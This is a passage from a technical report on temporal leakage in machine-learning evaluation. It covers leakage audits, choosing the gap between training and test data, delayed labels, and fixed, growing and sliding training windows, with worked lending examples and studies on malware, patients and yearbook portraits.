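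Software can enforce the rule. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), on predicting students' results from their activity in online courses, removes rows dated after the prediction time from every source table before joining them. Joining or averaging the full tables first can carry later data into an earlier record. The program also records the latest timestamp among the rows used for each group of inputs and stops if it is later than the cutoff. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), which describes a system for detecting money laundering, uses property-based testing, in which a program generates many cases and searches for one that breaks a stated rule. These tests found timing defects that review had missed.

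### Checks on a finished split

The simplest check compares the latest training date with the earliest test date and lists the customers, loans or events that appear on both sides. *SplitLight* (Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues, 2026) automates this for recommender systems, which predict what a user will choose next. Leave-one-out, a common test for such systems, holds out each user's last action and trains on everything else. Running the tool on Diginetica, a log of clicks in online shops, showed that the training and test periods overlapped completely and that 89% of the test targets had leakage.

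Volodkevich and colleagues trained the same recommender with leave-one-out and with a single cut by date. They scored it by NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right items are near the top of a list of ten. On MovieLens-1M, a film-ratings dataset, the score was 0.186 with leave-one-out and 0.091 with the cut by date. On a fashion dataset, the scores were 0.132 and 0.134. The two splits test different actions, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. The tool also counts tied timestamps, which affect more than half of the ratings in MovieLens-1M. A user's "last" rating is therefore often arbitrary, and shuffling the ties lowered the leave-one-out score by 9.5%.

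Checking for matching identifiers will miss copies stored under different names. Korkmaz searched gene-expression data from 14 ovarian cancer studies for nearly identical samples. Although each test study was kept entirely out of the training set, 21,435 pairs of these samples had one in the training set and the other in the test set.

Comparing a forward split with a size-matched random split, as Roth did, does not show whether the inputs contain information unavailable at prediction time, because a leaked input raises both scores. When Korkmaz added each patient's average outcome as an input in a small artificial dataset, AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.92, although no patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

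Korkmaz's package looks for inputs that may leak the outcome by scanning them one at a time and flagging any whose association with the outcome reaches 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulations, the scan caught a slightly noisy copy of the outcome in all 50 datasets but never caught three subtler leaks, one of which was a future measurement. An analyst should therefore also check when each of the inputs the model relies on most was created, and retrain without the doubtful ones.

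Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, used hospital notes to predict whether a patient would go home the day after spine surgery. Even a note written before the prediction can mention the planned discharge. The researchers therefore first trained a language model on the notes and found the words that most influenced its predictions. Before training the final models, they masked the influential words that also appeared on a list of discharge terms. They chose these words using only training notes.

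Their rule for selecting notes also depended on the outcome. They used notes from the day of surgery for patients who went home the next day, and notes up to two days before discharge for the others. A note from the third day after surgery therefore showed that the patient had not gone home on the first. The cutoff for including notes should depend only on the prediction time.

An analyst can test for leaks by shuffling the outcomes, rebuilding the inputs and retraining the model. If the score is still clearly above chance, the procedure is leaking the outcomes to the model. The shuffling must come before any input is computed from the outcomes, because shuffling later would break the link between those inputs and the outcomes and hide the leak.

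This check is poor at detecting inputs that look ahead. Korkmaz's simulations used a quicker version, which keeps the model's predictions and tests whether they match the real outcomes better than shuffled ones. With 100 records and a real signal, it gave a positive result in 65% of datasets with a look-ahead input and 57% of datasets with no leak, because it responds to any predictive signal, legitimate or not. Trying a crude method that should score poorly can reveal more, as with the rain forecasts from station and date alone.

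### A leaderboard that released its labels too early

A crude method of this kind got a perfect score on part of the Temporal Graph Benchmark, a public set of datasets for comparing models. A temporal graph is a list of interactions, each linking two things at a recorded time, such as a user and a music genre. In *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) audited the task of predicting how a user's future interactions will divide among categories such as genres. The task's four datasets cover trade between countries, music listening, posts on Reddit and transfers of cryptocurrency tokens. Simple methods that repeat or average a user's past labels had often beaten neural networks that learn from the interactions on this task.

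In the trade data, a year's transactions have the same timestamp as that year's label, which is simply how that year's trade was divided among partners. The benchmark's code lets a model process these transactions before predicting the label. Wang and colleagues ran an untrained counter that adds up the transactions, and it scored a perfect 1.000. When they withheld the current year's transactions, it scored 0.855.

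The other three datasets have a new label every day. According to the documentation, each label describes the following week. After scoring a prediction, the code immediately gives the model the true label for use the next day. If the documentation were right, the model would receive each label with six days of the week it describes still to come.

Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing each label with the user's interactions on single days, from 8 days before the label's date to 8 days after it. The match peaked sharply about five days after the date, whereas a weekly label should match seven days about equally well. Each label therefore describes only one day, which the script that generated the labels confirmed.

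On the Reddit data, a prediction on day 10 is therefore about day 15. The newest label the model could legitimately have is day 4's, which describes day 9. The code also supplied the labels of days 5 to 9, which describe days 10 to 14, so the model was forecasting the day after the latest one covered by its labels instead of five days ahead.

To correct this, the researchers withheld each label until the day it describes had ended, and all interactions from the prediction time onward. They did this in training, validation and testing. A model trained with early labels learns to rely on them, so correcting only the test would have left a mismatch between training and testing that also affected the results. The table gives NDCG@10 before and after the correction. NAVIS, the leading learned method, can use either past labels or interactions.

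| Method | Music | Reddit | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest label | 0.357 → 0.311 | 0.369 → 0.308 | 0.430 → 0.362 |
| Moving average of past labels | 0.509 → 0.476 | 0.559 → 0.531 | 0.508 → 0.451 |
| NAVIS with past labels | 0.527 → 0.501 | 0.569 → 0.549 | 0.513 → 0.439 |
| NAVIS with interactions | 0.520 → 0.520 | 0.552 → 0.552 | 0.444 → 0.444 |

Across these three datasets, the correction lowered the scores of methods that use only past labels by 3% to 17% and did not change the scores of methods that use only interactions. Before the correction, NAVIS with past labels ranked first among these four methods on every dataset. Afterwards, NAVIS with interactions led on music and Reddit, and the moving average led on tokens. The lead on Reddit is only 0.003, but it appeared in all three training runs. In a ranking of eight methods, which includes weighted averages that Wang and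 colleagues built, NAVIS with past labels fell from first to seventh on tokens.

Leaks inflated scores more when the leaked information was closer in time to the target. On Reddit, delaying labels by three days, which hides those from the two days just before the target, removed about 90% of the inflation for the method that repeats the latest label. The code also leaked about 100 interactions per prediction from just after the prediction time. Withholding them changed the scores of simple counters by at most 0.0002, because these interactions happened within hours of the prediction and the label describes a much later day.

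The researchers did not retune NAVIS after the correction, so its corrected scores may be somewhat low. The corrected scores of all the label-based methods may still be too high, because they were computed as if each label arrived as soon as its day ended. Working systems usually get their labels later, and the scores fell as the delay grew.

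## Choosing the gap between training and test data

The gap is the set of records between the last training record and the first test record. A forward test skips these records because their outcomes would not yet have been recorded when the model was trained.

### The shortest gap that avoids leakage

Let H be the label horizon and D the label delay. Events settle the outcome of a record from time s by s + H, and the lender has that outcome on file at s + H + D. A model that makes its first prediction at time t can learn from the record only if

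s + H + D ≤ t

The latest usable record is therefore the one from time t − H − D, and the test skips the H + D − 1 records between that one and t. For the lender, H = 3 and D = 1. If the first test snapshot is 33, the last training snapshot is 33 − 4 = 29, and the test skips snapshots 30, 31 and 32.

It is easy to be off by one because the last training snapshot lies 4 months before the test, but the gap contains only 3 snapshots. Li gives the same rule without a label delay and calls it a gap of H, meaning the distance between the last training record and the test. An analyst who takes that to mean H skipped records loses one month of training data, which does little harm. Making the gap one month too short causes a leak. If the lender puts its last training snapshot only 3 months before the test, it trains on snapshot 30, whose outcome isn't on file until month 34.

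In scikit-learn, TimeSeriesSplit generates rounds of forward testing, and its gap argument counts skipped records. The lender should therefore set it to 3, not 4. The default is 0, which skips nothing. With four rounds, three test snapshots per round and a gap of 3, TimeSeriesSplit divides the 48 snapshots like this:

| Round | Trains on | Skips | Tests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–33 | 34–36 | 37–39 |
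| 2 | 1–36 | 37–39 | 40–42 |
| 3 | 1–39 | 40–42 | 43–45 |
| 4 | 1–42 | 43–45 | 46–48 |

TimeSeriesSplit measures the gap in rows. If the lender gives it 24,000 loan records in date order, 500 from each snapshot, a gap of 3 skips three loans, not three snapshots. A gap of 1,500 would work only if every snapshot had exactly 500 loans. It is safer to split the list of snapshot numbers, as in the table, and then select the loans in each snapshot.

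The rule has to hold for the first snapshot of each test period. In round 1, the newest training snapshot is 4 months old when the model scores snapshot 37 and 6 months old when it scores snapshot 39. The model would age the same way in use, because the lender keeps each model for 3 months. The delay in outcomes also limits how late a test can end. The outcomes for snapshot 48 arrive in month 52, so a lender that runs the test at the end of month 48 can evaluate predictions only up to snapshot 44.

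Shen and Kurshan (2023), in *Temporal Knowledge Distillation for Time Sensitive Financial Services Applications*, built such a gap into their tests of fraud detectors on six months of card payments. They assumed that a label takes one month to arrive, which allows time for customers to file claims and for the claims to be processed. In one test, they trained on November and December, skipped January, and tested on February to April. Even a payment from December 31 would then have its label before the test period began.

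Retraining and releasing a model also take time. If they take R months, the condition becomes s + H + D + R ≤ t, and the gap grows to H + D + R − 1 records. If the lender needs a month to check and approve each new model, the last training snapshot for a test at month 33 is month 28. Shen and Kurshan consider retraining time a serious problem in fraud detection, where criminals can switch tactics within hours. To shorten it, they trained each new model on the newest month alone and added the predictions of older models as extra targets.

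The retraining schedule can widen the gap further. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicts whether criminals will use a newly added bank account number for fraudulent transfers within 30 days. The labels for September are complete at the end of October, and the bank updates the model in early November, when the newest training record is about a month old. If the next update comes in early December, that record is about two months old when the bank replaces the model.

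### What goes wrong when the gap is too short

Suppose 30 of the loans open at snapshot 33 default within the next 3 months, 10 in each of months 34, 35 and 36. If the lender leaves no gap, it trains on snapshot 32, whose outcomes cover months 33 to 35. The 20 loans that default in months 34 and 35 are therefore labelled "default" in both the training set and the test set. The model can get two thirds of the defaults right just by recognising these loans, which Hendel's mortgage experiment showed to be easy.

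The overlap shrinks by one month with each snapshot the lender skips:

| Last training snapshot | Months its outcome covers | Months shared with the test outcome (34–36) | Outcome on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 33–35 | 34, 35 | Month 36 |
| 31 | 32–34 | 34 | Month 35 |
| 30 | 31–33 | None | Month 34 |
| 29 | 30–32 | None | Month 33 |

When the outcome is a sum, such as a customer's total payments over H months, the correlation formula from Li's noise experiment applies, with H in place of 20. If the monthly amounts are independent and each has variance σ², each total has variance Hσ² and two totals d months apart have covariance (H − d)σ², so their correlation is (H − d)/H. For H = 3, the correlation is 2/3 for records one month apart, 1/3 for two months and 0 for three.

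A gap slightly too short to cover the overlap did no visible harm in Li's experiment, but the effect depends on the model and its inputs, so it is safer to use the dates to set a long enough gap.

Snapshot 30 shares no outcome months with snapshot 33, but the lender still can't train on it at month 33, because a default in month 33 gets onto the lender's files only in month 34. A model trained on snapshot 30 would therefore use defaults that the lender hadn't yet recorded. Using them makes little difference while conditions are stable.

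The gap matters when conditions change. In the earlier example, the default rate rises from 2% to 6% at snapshot 37. In round 2 of the table of rounds, the model forecasts snapshots 40 to 42 after training on snapshots 1 to 36, all at the old rate, as the lender's real model would have. Without a gap, round 2 would train on snapshots up to 39, three of them at 6%, and the tested model would adapt to the new rate three months earlier than the lender's real model could have.

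### Whether to make the gap longer

Some analysts also use the gap to make the test records more independent of the training records. Li advises a gap of H plus two to three times the memory of the data, meaning the time over which the dependence between records fades. If the dependence between the lender's records falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 6 months, Li's advice would put the last training snapshot 15 to 21 months before the test. For a test at snapshot 33, training would end between snapshots 12 and 18 instead of at 29. Waiting two memory lengths beyond H leaves about 14% of the dependence, and waiting three leaves about 5%.

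The argument for this uses a companion to Li's bound on the leak from later training data. The expected loss on a test record differs from the expected loss on a record independent of the training data by at most 2M[β(δ⁻) + β(δ⁺)], where δ⁻ is the distance back to the nearest earlier training record and δ⁺ is the distance forward to the nearest later one. A forward test has no later training records, so the second term is zero, and a long gap makes the first term small. The test then estimates the model's loss on an independent record. If the data are stationary, that loss depends only on how many records the model trained on, which makes it convenient for comparing models.

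But the records the lender needs to predict are related to its training records. Most of the loans it scores in month 49 are loans it had in month 45, and its model should benefit from that. Suppose one of the inputs is the number of late payments in the last 12 months. At snapshot 33 this input covers months 22 to 33, which include months 30 to 32, the outcome window of snapshot 29. An analyst who wanted the training and test sets to share no months would have to end training at snapshot 18, whose outcome window closes in month 21. Using this input is not leakage, though, because at the end of month 33 the lender knows who paid late in month 31, and the deployed model will have the same input.

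Rabinowicz and Rosset's condition for valid cross-validation also supports using a gap no longer than the one in deployment, because a longer gap makes the training data less informative about the test records than about the real targets.

An argument from Li also supports this side. In a forward test, each model depends only on data from before the records it scores. The differences between the loss on each record and the loss expected given the past therefore average out to zero, however strongly the records depend on one another. This means the test can fairly measure how well the model did over that period without assuming that the dependence fades. Li doesn't apply this argument to the length of the gap, but it implies that a forward test needs no extra gap to be valid.

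An extra gap also means testing an older model than the one the lender would use. Suppose the lender trains on the 12 latest usable snapshots and tests at snapshot 45, and the default rate again rises from 2% to 6% at snapshot 37. With only the necessary gap, the lender trains on snapshots 30 to 41, five of which have the new rate. The average default rate in training is 3.7%, so the model forecasts about 37 defaults per 1,000 loans when 60 occur. If training instead ends 15 months before the test, it covers snapshots 19 to 30, and the model forecasts 20. The test would then show a shortfall of 40 defaults per 1,000 loans, when the model the lender would use falls short by about 23.

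The gap in a forward test should therefore match the gap in deployment. A longer gap makes sense if the deployed model will be that old, for example because the lender retrains only once a year, or if the label delay varies, in which case D should be the longest delay that commonly occurs. Tests that also train on data from after the test period need records removed on both sides of that period. To measure how quickly its model goes stale, the lender can run the forward test twice on the same test snapshots, with a short and a long gap, and compare the scores.

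### Labels that arrive at different times

The formula assumes that every label takes equally long to arrive. In fraud detection, bad outcomes usually become known before good ones. In the bank data that Amekoe and colleagues studied, most fraudulent account numbers came to light within a few days, while the bank waited 30 days before labelling a number genuine if no fraud had been found. About 540 of the roughly 540,000 new account numbers each month were fraudulent.

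Suppose 432 of those 540 frauds come to light within 10 days. If the bank trains only on records that have a label after 10 days, it has 432 frauds and no genuine accounts. If it instead counts every account without a fraud report as genuine, it trains the model on 108 fraudulent accounts labelled as genuine, and nothing in the data shows which labels are wrong.

The lender would have a similar problem if it trained on recent snapshots too early. Assume that 1% of loans default each month, so about 3% default within the label horizon, and that each default gets onto the files one month after it happens. At the end of month 33, the files show defaults up to month 32. A naive count gives these default rates:

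| Snapshot | Outcome months | Months on file by the end of month 33 | Apparent default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 30–32 | 3 of 3 | 3% |
| 30 | 31–33 | 2 of 3 | 2% |
| 31 | 32–34 | 1 of 3 | 1% |
| 32 | 33–35 | 0 of 3 | 0% |

The default rate appears to fall toward zero, although the true rate has not changed. A model with any input correlated with the date can learn this false trend and will then forecast too few defaults.

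Admitting only values that were available at prediction time doesn't prevent this error, because each of these defaults was on file at that time. The lender also has to keep a snapshot out of the training set until the waiting period has ended for all its records, so H + D must be long enough for the slowest label to arrive.

The same recent records cause a different error in a historical test. The database now contains their final labels, so training on those labels leaks future outcomes. Restoring the labels as they stood at the time avoids the leak, but the model then learns the false trend. Leaving these records out of training avoids both problems.

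While a bank waits for complete labels, it leaves frauds it already knows about out of the training data. Amekoe and colleagues therefore compared updating a model as soon as each label arrives with retraining monthly on complete labels. Over eight months of bank data, the best monthly method, which used XGBoost, consistently beat the best continuously updated one, an adaptive random forest. The two methods use different algorithms as well as different data, so the result doesn't show how much the early fraud labels help.

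A label can also change after it arrives. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) explains that antivirus products often give a new malicious file a generic label and replace it once they have a more specific signature. It cites research that found labels may not settle until 20 or 30 days after a threat appears. A malware detector tested by date therefore needs a gap of about a month between its training and test data. A researcher who downloads the labels years later gets only the settled version, so without the gap the detector would train on labels that no antivirus product had assigned by the start of the test period.

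A gap of any length does not help with labels that never arrive. A bank finds out whether an applicant would have repaid only if it grants the loan. Suppose that 100 applicants are bad risks, and the model rejects 80 of them and approves 20. If the bank audits the model by lending to 10% of the rejected applicants, it learns the truth about 8 of the 80 and all 20 of those approved. The model's recall, the share of bad risks that it catches, then appears to be 8/28, or 29%, but is actually 80%.

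Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, simulated a stream of credit decisions with an audit of this kind. The recall estimated from the available labels was too low by 0.43 on average. When every label arrived, but about 25 records late, the estimate was off by 0.007. That delay was short compared with the roughly 100 recent records used for each estimate, so the simulation is weak evidence about long delays.

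Prati and de Faria then filled in the missing labels with the model's own calibrated probabilities, which reduced the error to about 0.01. The correction worked less well when labels took much longer to arrive for bad cases than for good ones. Recall was then too high by 0.09, because good cases were over-represented among the labels available for calibration.

### How much a longer delay costs

Performance tends to fall as the delay grows. Prati and de Faria cite another 2026 study, by Parreira and Prati, that found this when comparing seven levels of delay on eleven datasets.

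Amekoe and colleagues show when this happens, using five artificial streams of a million records each, in which they knew when the conditions changed. They used the first 10% of each stream to tune and train initial models and the rest to test them in about 90 batches. They delayed the labels by random amounts, varying the average delay from 0 to 70,000 records. With longer delays, all types of model took longer to recover after a change. But on two streams, where the changes were slight, the average loss of AUC was very small, and some models even scored higher with a delay than without.

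In the streams with abrupt changes, the conditions changed every 250,000 records. With an average delay of 70,000 records, more than a quarter of each period had passed before most of the labels from its first records arrived. Until then, the models applied the old rule to new cases. If the rule barely changes, the delay does little harm because an older model is nearly as good as a new one.

These delays are artificial because few public datasets record when each label arrived, and researchers set them in different ways. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) sets the delay at 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the length of each stream and compares the results with a run without delay. It uses percentages because a fixed delay of 1,000 records would be about 2.2% of a widely used electricity dataset but only 0.17% of a much larger one on forest cover. A percentage makes results comparable between datasets,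 but it can't replace a measured delay, since the lender's outcomes take 4 months to arrive whether it has 500 loans or 50,000.

A delay in labels also leaves fewer recent cases for checking a model in use, which matters most for rare outcomes. Recall cannot be computed on a window of records that contains no confirmed case of the outcome. Prati and de Faria give the chance of this for the latest W records as (1 − p)^(W − Δ), where p is the share of records with the outcome and Δ is the number of records by which labels are late. For a window of 60 records and an outcome that occurs in 5% of records, the chance is about 5% without delay and 17% with a delay of 25 records.

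According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring systems that score payments for risk, the wait for labels is also when drift is most likely to go unnoticed. If the lender's default rate rises at snapshot 37, it can't fully score its forecasts from that snapshot until month 41. By then it has made four more rounds of forecasts with a model trained only on data from before the rise.

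## What fixed, growing and sliding training windows measure

The gap determines where the training data end, but the analyst also has to decide where they begin and whether to retrain as the test moves forward. With a fixed window, the analyst trains one model on a single period and tests it on successively later periods without retraining. A growing window always starts at the first record and lengthens at each retraining. A sliding window keeps a constant length and moves forward, so each retraining adds the newest records and drops the oldest.

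Other authors use these words differently. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) uses "fixed windowing" for windows of fixed length that move forward with retraining, which this report calls sliding windows. Forecasters call the last date in the training data the "origin". Svetunkov's guide to forecasting software, *Rolling Origin* (2026), uses "rolling origin" for any test in which that date moves, whether the training data grow or keep a constant length.

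### The lender's three schedules

At the end of month 48 the lender has final outcomes up to snapshot 44, so it tests on snapshots 33 to 44. Because it retrains every 3 months, each test period covers three snapshots. Suppose it sets the sliding window to 24 months. Every training period then ends 4 months before the first snapshot it is tested on, except under the fixed window:

| Test period | Fixed window | Age of the fixed model (months) | Growing window | Sliding window |
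|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33–35 | 1–29 | 4–6 | 1–29 | 6–29 |
| 36–38 | 1–29 | 7–9 | 1–32 | 9–32 |
| 39–41 | 1–29 | 10–12 | 1–35 | 12–35 |
| 42–44 | 1–29 | 13–15 | 1–38 | 15–38 |

A model's age here is the time from its last training snapshot to the snapshot it is scored on. The growing and sliding models are always 4 to 6 months old.

With the fixed window, the lender measures how fast one trained model's performance declines, which is the right test for a model that nobody will retrain soon. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) score each model on every later period in the data, not only the next one, because hospitals still use risk scores developed years ago.

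The lender measures the performance of a routine that retrains on all history with the growing window, or only on recent history with the sliding window. Each result describes the routine rather than a single model, because each of the four test periods has its own model. At the end of month 48, the lender will train a new model on snapshots 1–44 (growing) or 21–44 (sliding), and the first outcomes for its predictions will arrive in month 52.

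### What each score mixes together

A fixed window confounds the age of the model with the difficulty of the period. In the earlier example, the default rate jumps from 2% to 6% at snapshot 37. The fixed model forecasts 20 defaults per 1,000 loans throughout, which is right for snapshots 33–35, about 27 too low for 36–38, and 40 too low from then on. The growing model tested on 39–41 trained on snapshots 1–35, so it is six months younger, but it also forecasts 20 and is 40 too low. The default rate changed after both models had finished training, so the fixed model's extra six months of age added no error.

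A score can also change between periods even when the model separates good loans from bad equally well. Suppose the lender's model always catches 80% of defaults and wrongly flags 10% of good loans. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall, which is 80% here, and precision, the share of flagged loans that default.

| Default rate | Defaults caught, per 1,000 loans | Good loans flagged | Precision | F1 |
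|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 14% | 0.24 |
| 6% | 48 of 60 | 94 of 940 | 34% | 0.48 |

F1 doubles even though the model behaves as before. If the default rate fell instead, F1 would drop and the lender would think the model had decayed. Prati and de Faria therefore recommend tracking recall and specificity (the share of good loans that the model leaves unflagged). Neither changes with the default rate as long as the defaulting loans and the good loans each stay the same kind of loans.

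With a growing window, each model trains on more data and newer data than the one before, so the two effects are confounded. The lender's first growing model trains on 29 snapshots and its last on 38, which adds nine newer months and 31% more records. If the score improves from one test period to the next, the cause may be the extra records, the newer conditions they describe, or an easier test period.

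Shortening a sliding window changes both the amount of training data and its average age. Cutting the window from 24 to 12 months removes half the records and makes the average record six months newer. If the shorter window scores better, the newer data may have outweighed the loss of useful records, or the old records may have been misleading, so that removing them helped.

The lender can separate these effects by testing several models on the same loans, say those in snapshots 42–44:

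| Training data | Amount, in snapshots | Average snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| All of 1–38 | 38 | 19.5 |
| A random sample of 1–38 | 24 | 19.5 |
| All of 15–38 | 24 | 26.5 |
| All of 27–38 | 12 | 32.5 |
| All of 15–26 | 12 | 20.5 |

Comparing all of months 1–38 with the random sample shows the effect of the amount of data, because both cover the same months. The random sample and months 15–38 contain the same amount of data but differ in recency. Months 15–26 and 27–38 also differ in recency, with the advantage that both contain the same number of consecutive months as well as the same amount of data. Zhou and colleagues used the random-sample control on eight medical prediction tasks, sampling the full history down to the size of the sliding window. Which window predicted better varied from task to task.

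### A grid of training periods against test periods

The tidiest way to separate age from difficulty is to test every model on every later period. Here is such a grid for the lender, with a 24-month window and invented AUCs:

| Trained on | 33–35 | 36–38 | 39–41 | 42–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–29 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 9–32 | | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 12–35 | | | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 15–38 | | | | 0.77 |

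The top row is a fixed-window test, and its AUC falls by 0.04 in nine months. The diagonal, from 0.78 at the top left to 0.77 at the bottom right, is the sliding-window test. Every model on it is 4 to 6 months old, so age can't explain the dip to 0.74 for snapshots 39–41. In the last column, all four models score the same loans, and each extra three months of age lowers AUC by 0.01. Ageing accounts for 0.03 of the top row's 0.04 fall, and the other 0.01 is because the last test period was harder than the first.

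Averaging the grid by age can give a misleading curve of how models decay. The lender's models lose 0.01 every three months by construction, but the averages are 0.768 at 4–6 months, 0.753 at 7–9, 0.735 at 10–12 and 0.740 at 13–15, which wrongly suggests a recovery in the second year. The last average contains a single model on a single period, while the others include the hard months 39–41. Averaging the differences between models within each column avoids this problem, because both models in each difference are tested on the same loans.

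Even within a column, the models differ in both age and the months they were trained on. If snapshots 6–8 contained careless data entry, the model trained on 6–29 would do worse than its successors for a reason unrelated to age. No grid can fully separate the effects of age, training period and test period, because any two of them determine the third. Ageing is a more plausible explanation if several columns show the same pattern.

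### How fast models age: malware

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) ran an early and influential fixed-window test of malware detectors. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They trained the detectors on the 2014 apps and scored them month by month over 2015 and 2016. They kept the malicious share between 8% and 12% in every month, which largely prevents the F1 distortion described above.

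To compare detectors by a single number, they defined the area under time, or AUT. For a score f measured in N successive test periods,

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1.

AUT is the area under the curve of scores over time, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For the top row of the lender's grid it is (0.775 + 0.745 + 0.73)/3 = 0.75. The first and last periods count half as much as the others. A model that scored 0.75 in every period would have the same AUT, and so would one that fell steadily from 0.90 to 0.60. For a lender that retrains every three months, the falling model is much better than the other two, because only the first period matters. AUT suits comparisons of models that will stay in use for the whole stretch.

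| Detector | F1 in random 10-fold cross-validation | AUT of F1, trained once on 2014 | AUT of F1, retrained every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear classifier) | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| MaMaDroid (random forest) | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

A neural network with the same inputs as DREBIN reached 0.64 when trained once. DREBIN did better for the first few months and worse later, so the better choice depends on how long the detector must work without retraining. In random cross-validation, the two performed about equally well.

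Ageing explains only part of the fall from 0.91 to 0.58, because cross-validation also trained DREBIN on apps from three years instead of one, and on samples from nearly every malware family that appeared in the test set.

The monthly retraining in the last column used a growing window, so its gain combines the effects of newer apps and more apps. When Pendlebury and colleagues added only the 1% of each month's apps that the detector was least sure about, 709 in all, DREBIN's AUT rose from 0.577 to 0.708. Adding all 71,988 raised it to 0.818. The 709 apps brought more than half of the gain, which suggests that seeing some recent apps matters more than how many are added. A random 709 would probably have raised AUT less, though, because these were chosen for the detector's uncertainty about them.

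The paper also describes the retrained score as an upper limit, because somebody would have to label every app every month. It cites research that found antivirus verdicts settle only after about a year, so monthly retraining on the settled verdicts uses labels that would not have been available at the time.

All these results start from one training year. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, trained detectors on each year from 2014 to 2017 and tested each on the following year. The models were thus always the same age. On one dataset of 259,230 apps, the AUT of F1 was:

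| Detector | 2014 → 2015 | 2015 → 2016 | 2016 → 2017 | 2017 → 2018 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

A researcher who happened to use only 2017 and 2018 would have chosen MalScan, which was far behind in the three other tests. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over several starting years. This effect was smaller on their other dataset, where DREBIN's AUT stayed between 0.85 and 0.91.

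### How fast models age: patients, portraits and reviews

Flexible models often predict better than simpler ones when new but lose that advantage as they age. On US cancer registry data, Zhou and colleagues found that boosted trees and neural networks predicted five-year survival from colon and lung cancer better than logistic regression did for roughly four years after the end of training, and worse afterwards. However, their evaluation leaves no gap between the training and test years for the outcome to be observed. Training a model on patients diagnosed up to 2000 requires knowing who was alive in 2005, so nobody could have used it before then. The flexible models therefore led only in years before they could have been used.

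The same registry shows a sudden loss of accuracy that has little to do with a model's age. In 1988 the registry introduced new codes for how far a tumour had spread, and it dropped them in 2003. Several models that relied on these codes lost much of their accuracy around 2003. That would be 13 years after training for a model trained through 1990, but 3 years for one trained through 2000. Averaging accuracy by model age would make this sudden loss look gradual.

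*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) is the most thorough recent study of model ageing, and compares neural networks of different designs. Its main dataset has 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks, taken between 1905 and 2013, and the task is to tell male from female students. Holzinger and Colletti divided the portraits into 104 yearly slices, trained a model on everything up to each slice, and tested it on every slice, earlier and later. They did this for 21 network designs with five random starting points each, which makes 10,920 trained models. All of this took about 33 hours of computing on graphics processors because the images are tiny.

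They summarise each design by average accuracy on held-out portraits from the last training year, average accuracy on all later years, and the difference, which they call decay. Four of the designs show the pattern. The last column, computed from their figures, gives the decay as a share of the model's initial lead over the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

| Network | Last training year | Later years | Decay, in points | Share of the lead lost |
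|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-L, which looks for local patterns anywhere in the image | 93% | 79% | 13.7 | 32% |
| ConvNeXt-S, pretrained on other images and then frozen | 80% | 71% | 9.2 | 31% |
| DINOv3-S, pretrained on other images and then frozen | 66% | 58% | 7.9 | 50% |
| MLP-S, a small network with no built-in idea of space | 69% | 62% | 7.1 | 37% |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the designs that fit their own period best lose points of accuracy fastest. They attribute this to details such as hairstyles, which separate the sexes well within a period and then go out of fashion. But MLP-S started at 69%, only 19 points above guessing, and it lost a larger share of its accuracy above guessing than CNN-L did. CNN-L also remained the most accurate of all 21 designs on later years. Choosing the model that lost the fewest points would have meant using MLP-S, which was wrong 38% of the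 time, instead of CNN-L, which was wrong 21% of the time.

The yearbook results also show how much a fixed-window test depends on its starting point. CNN-L trained on portraits up to 1944 scored 97% on portraits from that year and 80% on later ones. When trained on portraits up to 1978, it scored 86% on portraits from that year and 91% on later ones. Of the 21 designs, 18 scored higher on portraits from after 1978 than on those from 1978 itself. The 1978 portraits were evidently hard to classify, so a test starting that year would make models appear to improve with age.

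Holzinger and Colletti also average by age, to draw what they call forgetting curves. The curves for all designs meet near 50% at the longest gaps. But with 104 slices, only models from the first four training periods can be tested at a gap of 100 slices, and those periods contain hardly any portraits. The models trained on 1905 alone were no better than guessing from the start. The far end of the curves therefore mostly reflects how little these early models had learned. Zhou and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own plots and grey out the points at the longest gaps.

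The study's text datasets gave a milder result. The researchers trained models to predict star ratings from 300,000 Amazon reviews written between 2014 and 2023. Networks that read the words in order had the lowest error when new, but their error grew fastest. When trained only on the first half of 2014, they did worse on later reviews than simple networks that ignore word order, with squared errors of 1.07 to 1.13 against 0.97 to 1.02. When trained on reviews up to the first half of 2020, they did better than the simple networks, with 0.71 to 0.75 against 0.79 to 0.82. The later models had more and newer training data and were tested over fewer years, so a growing window can't show which of these differences removed the disadvantage.

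When classifying scientific papers by subject, all families of networks trained on the data lost a similar amount of AUC over time, 2.7 to 3.4 points from a starting level of 97% to 98%. All of them used word representations from a language model published in 2019, which had been trained on text written after many of the training periods ended. This probably made the decay look slower than it would have been at the time.

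### Test-then-train: a test period of one record

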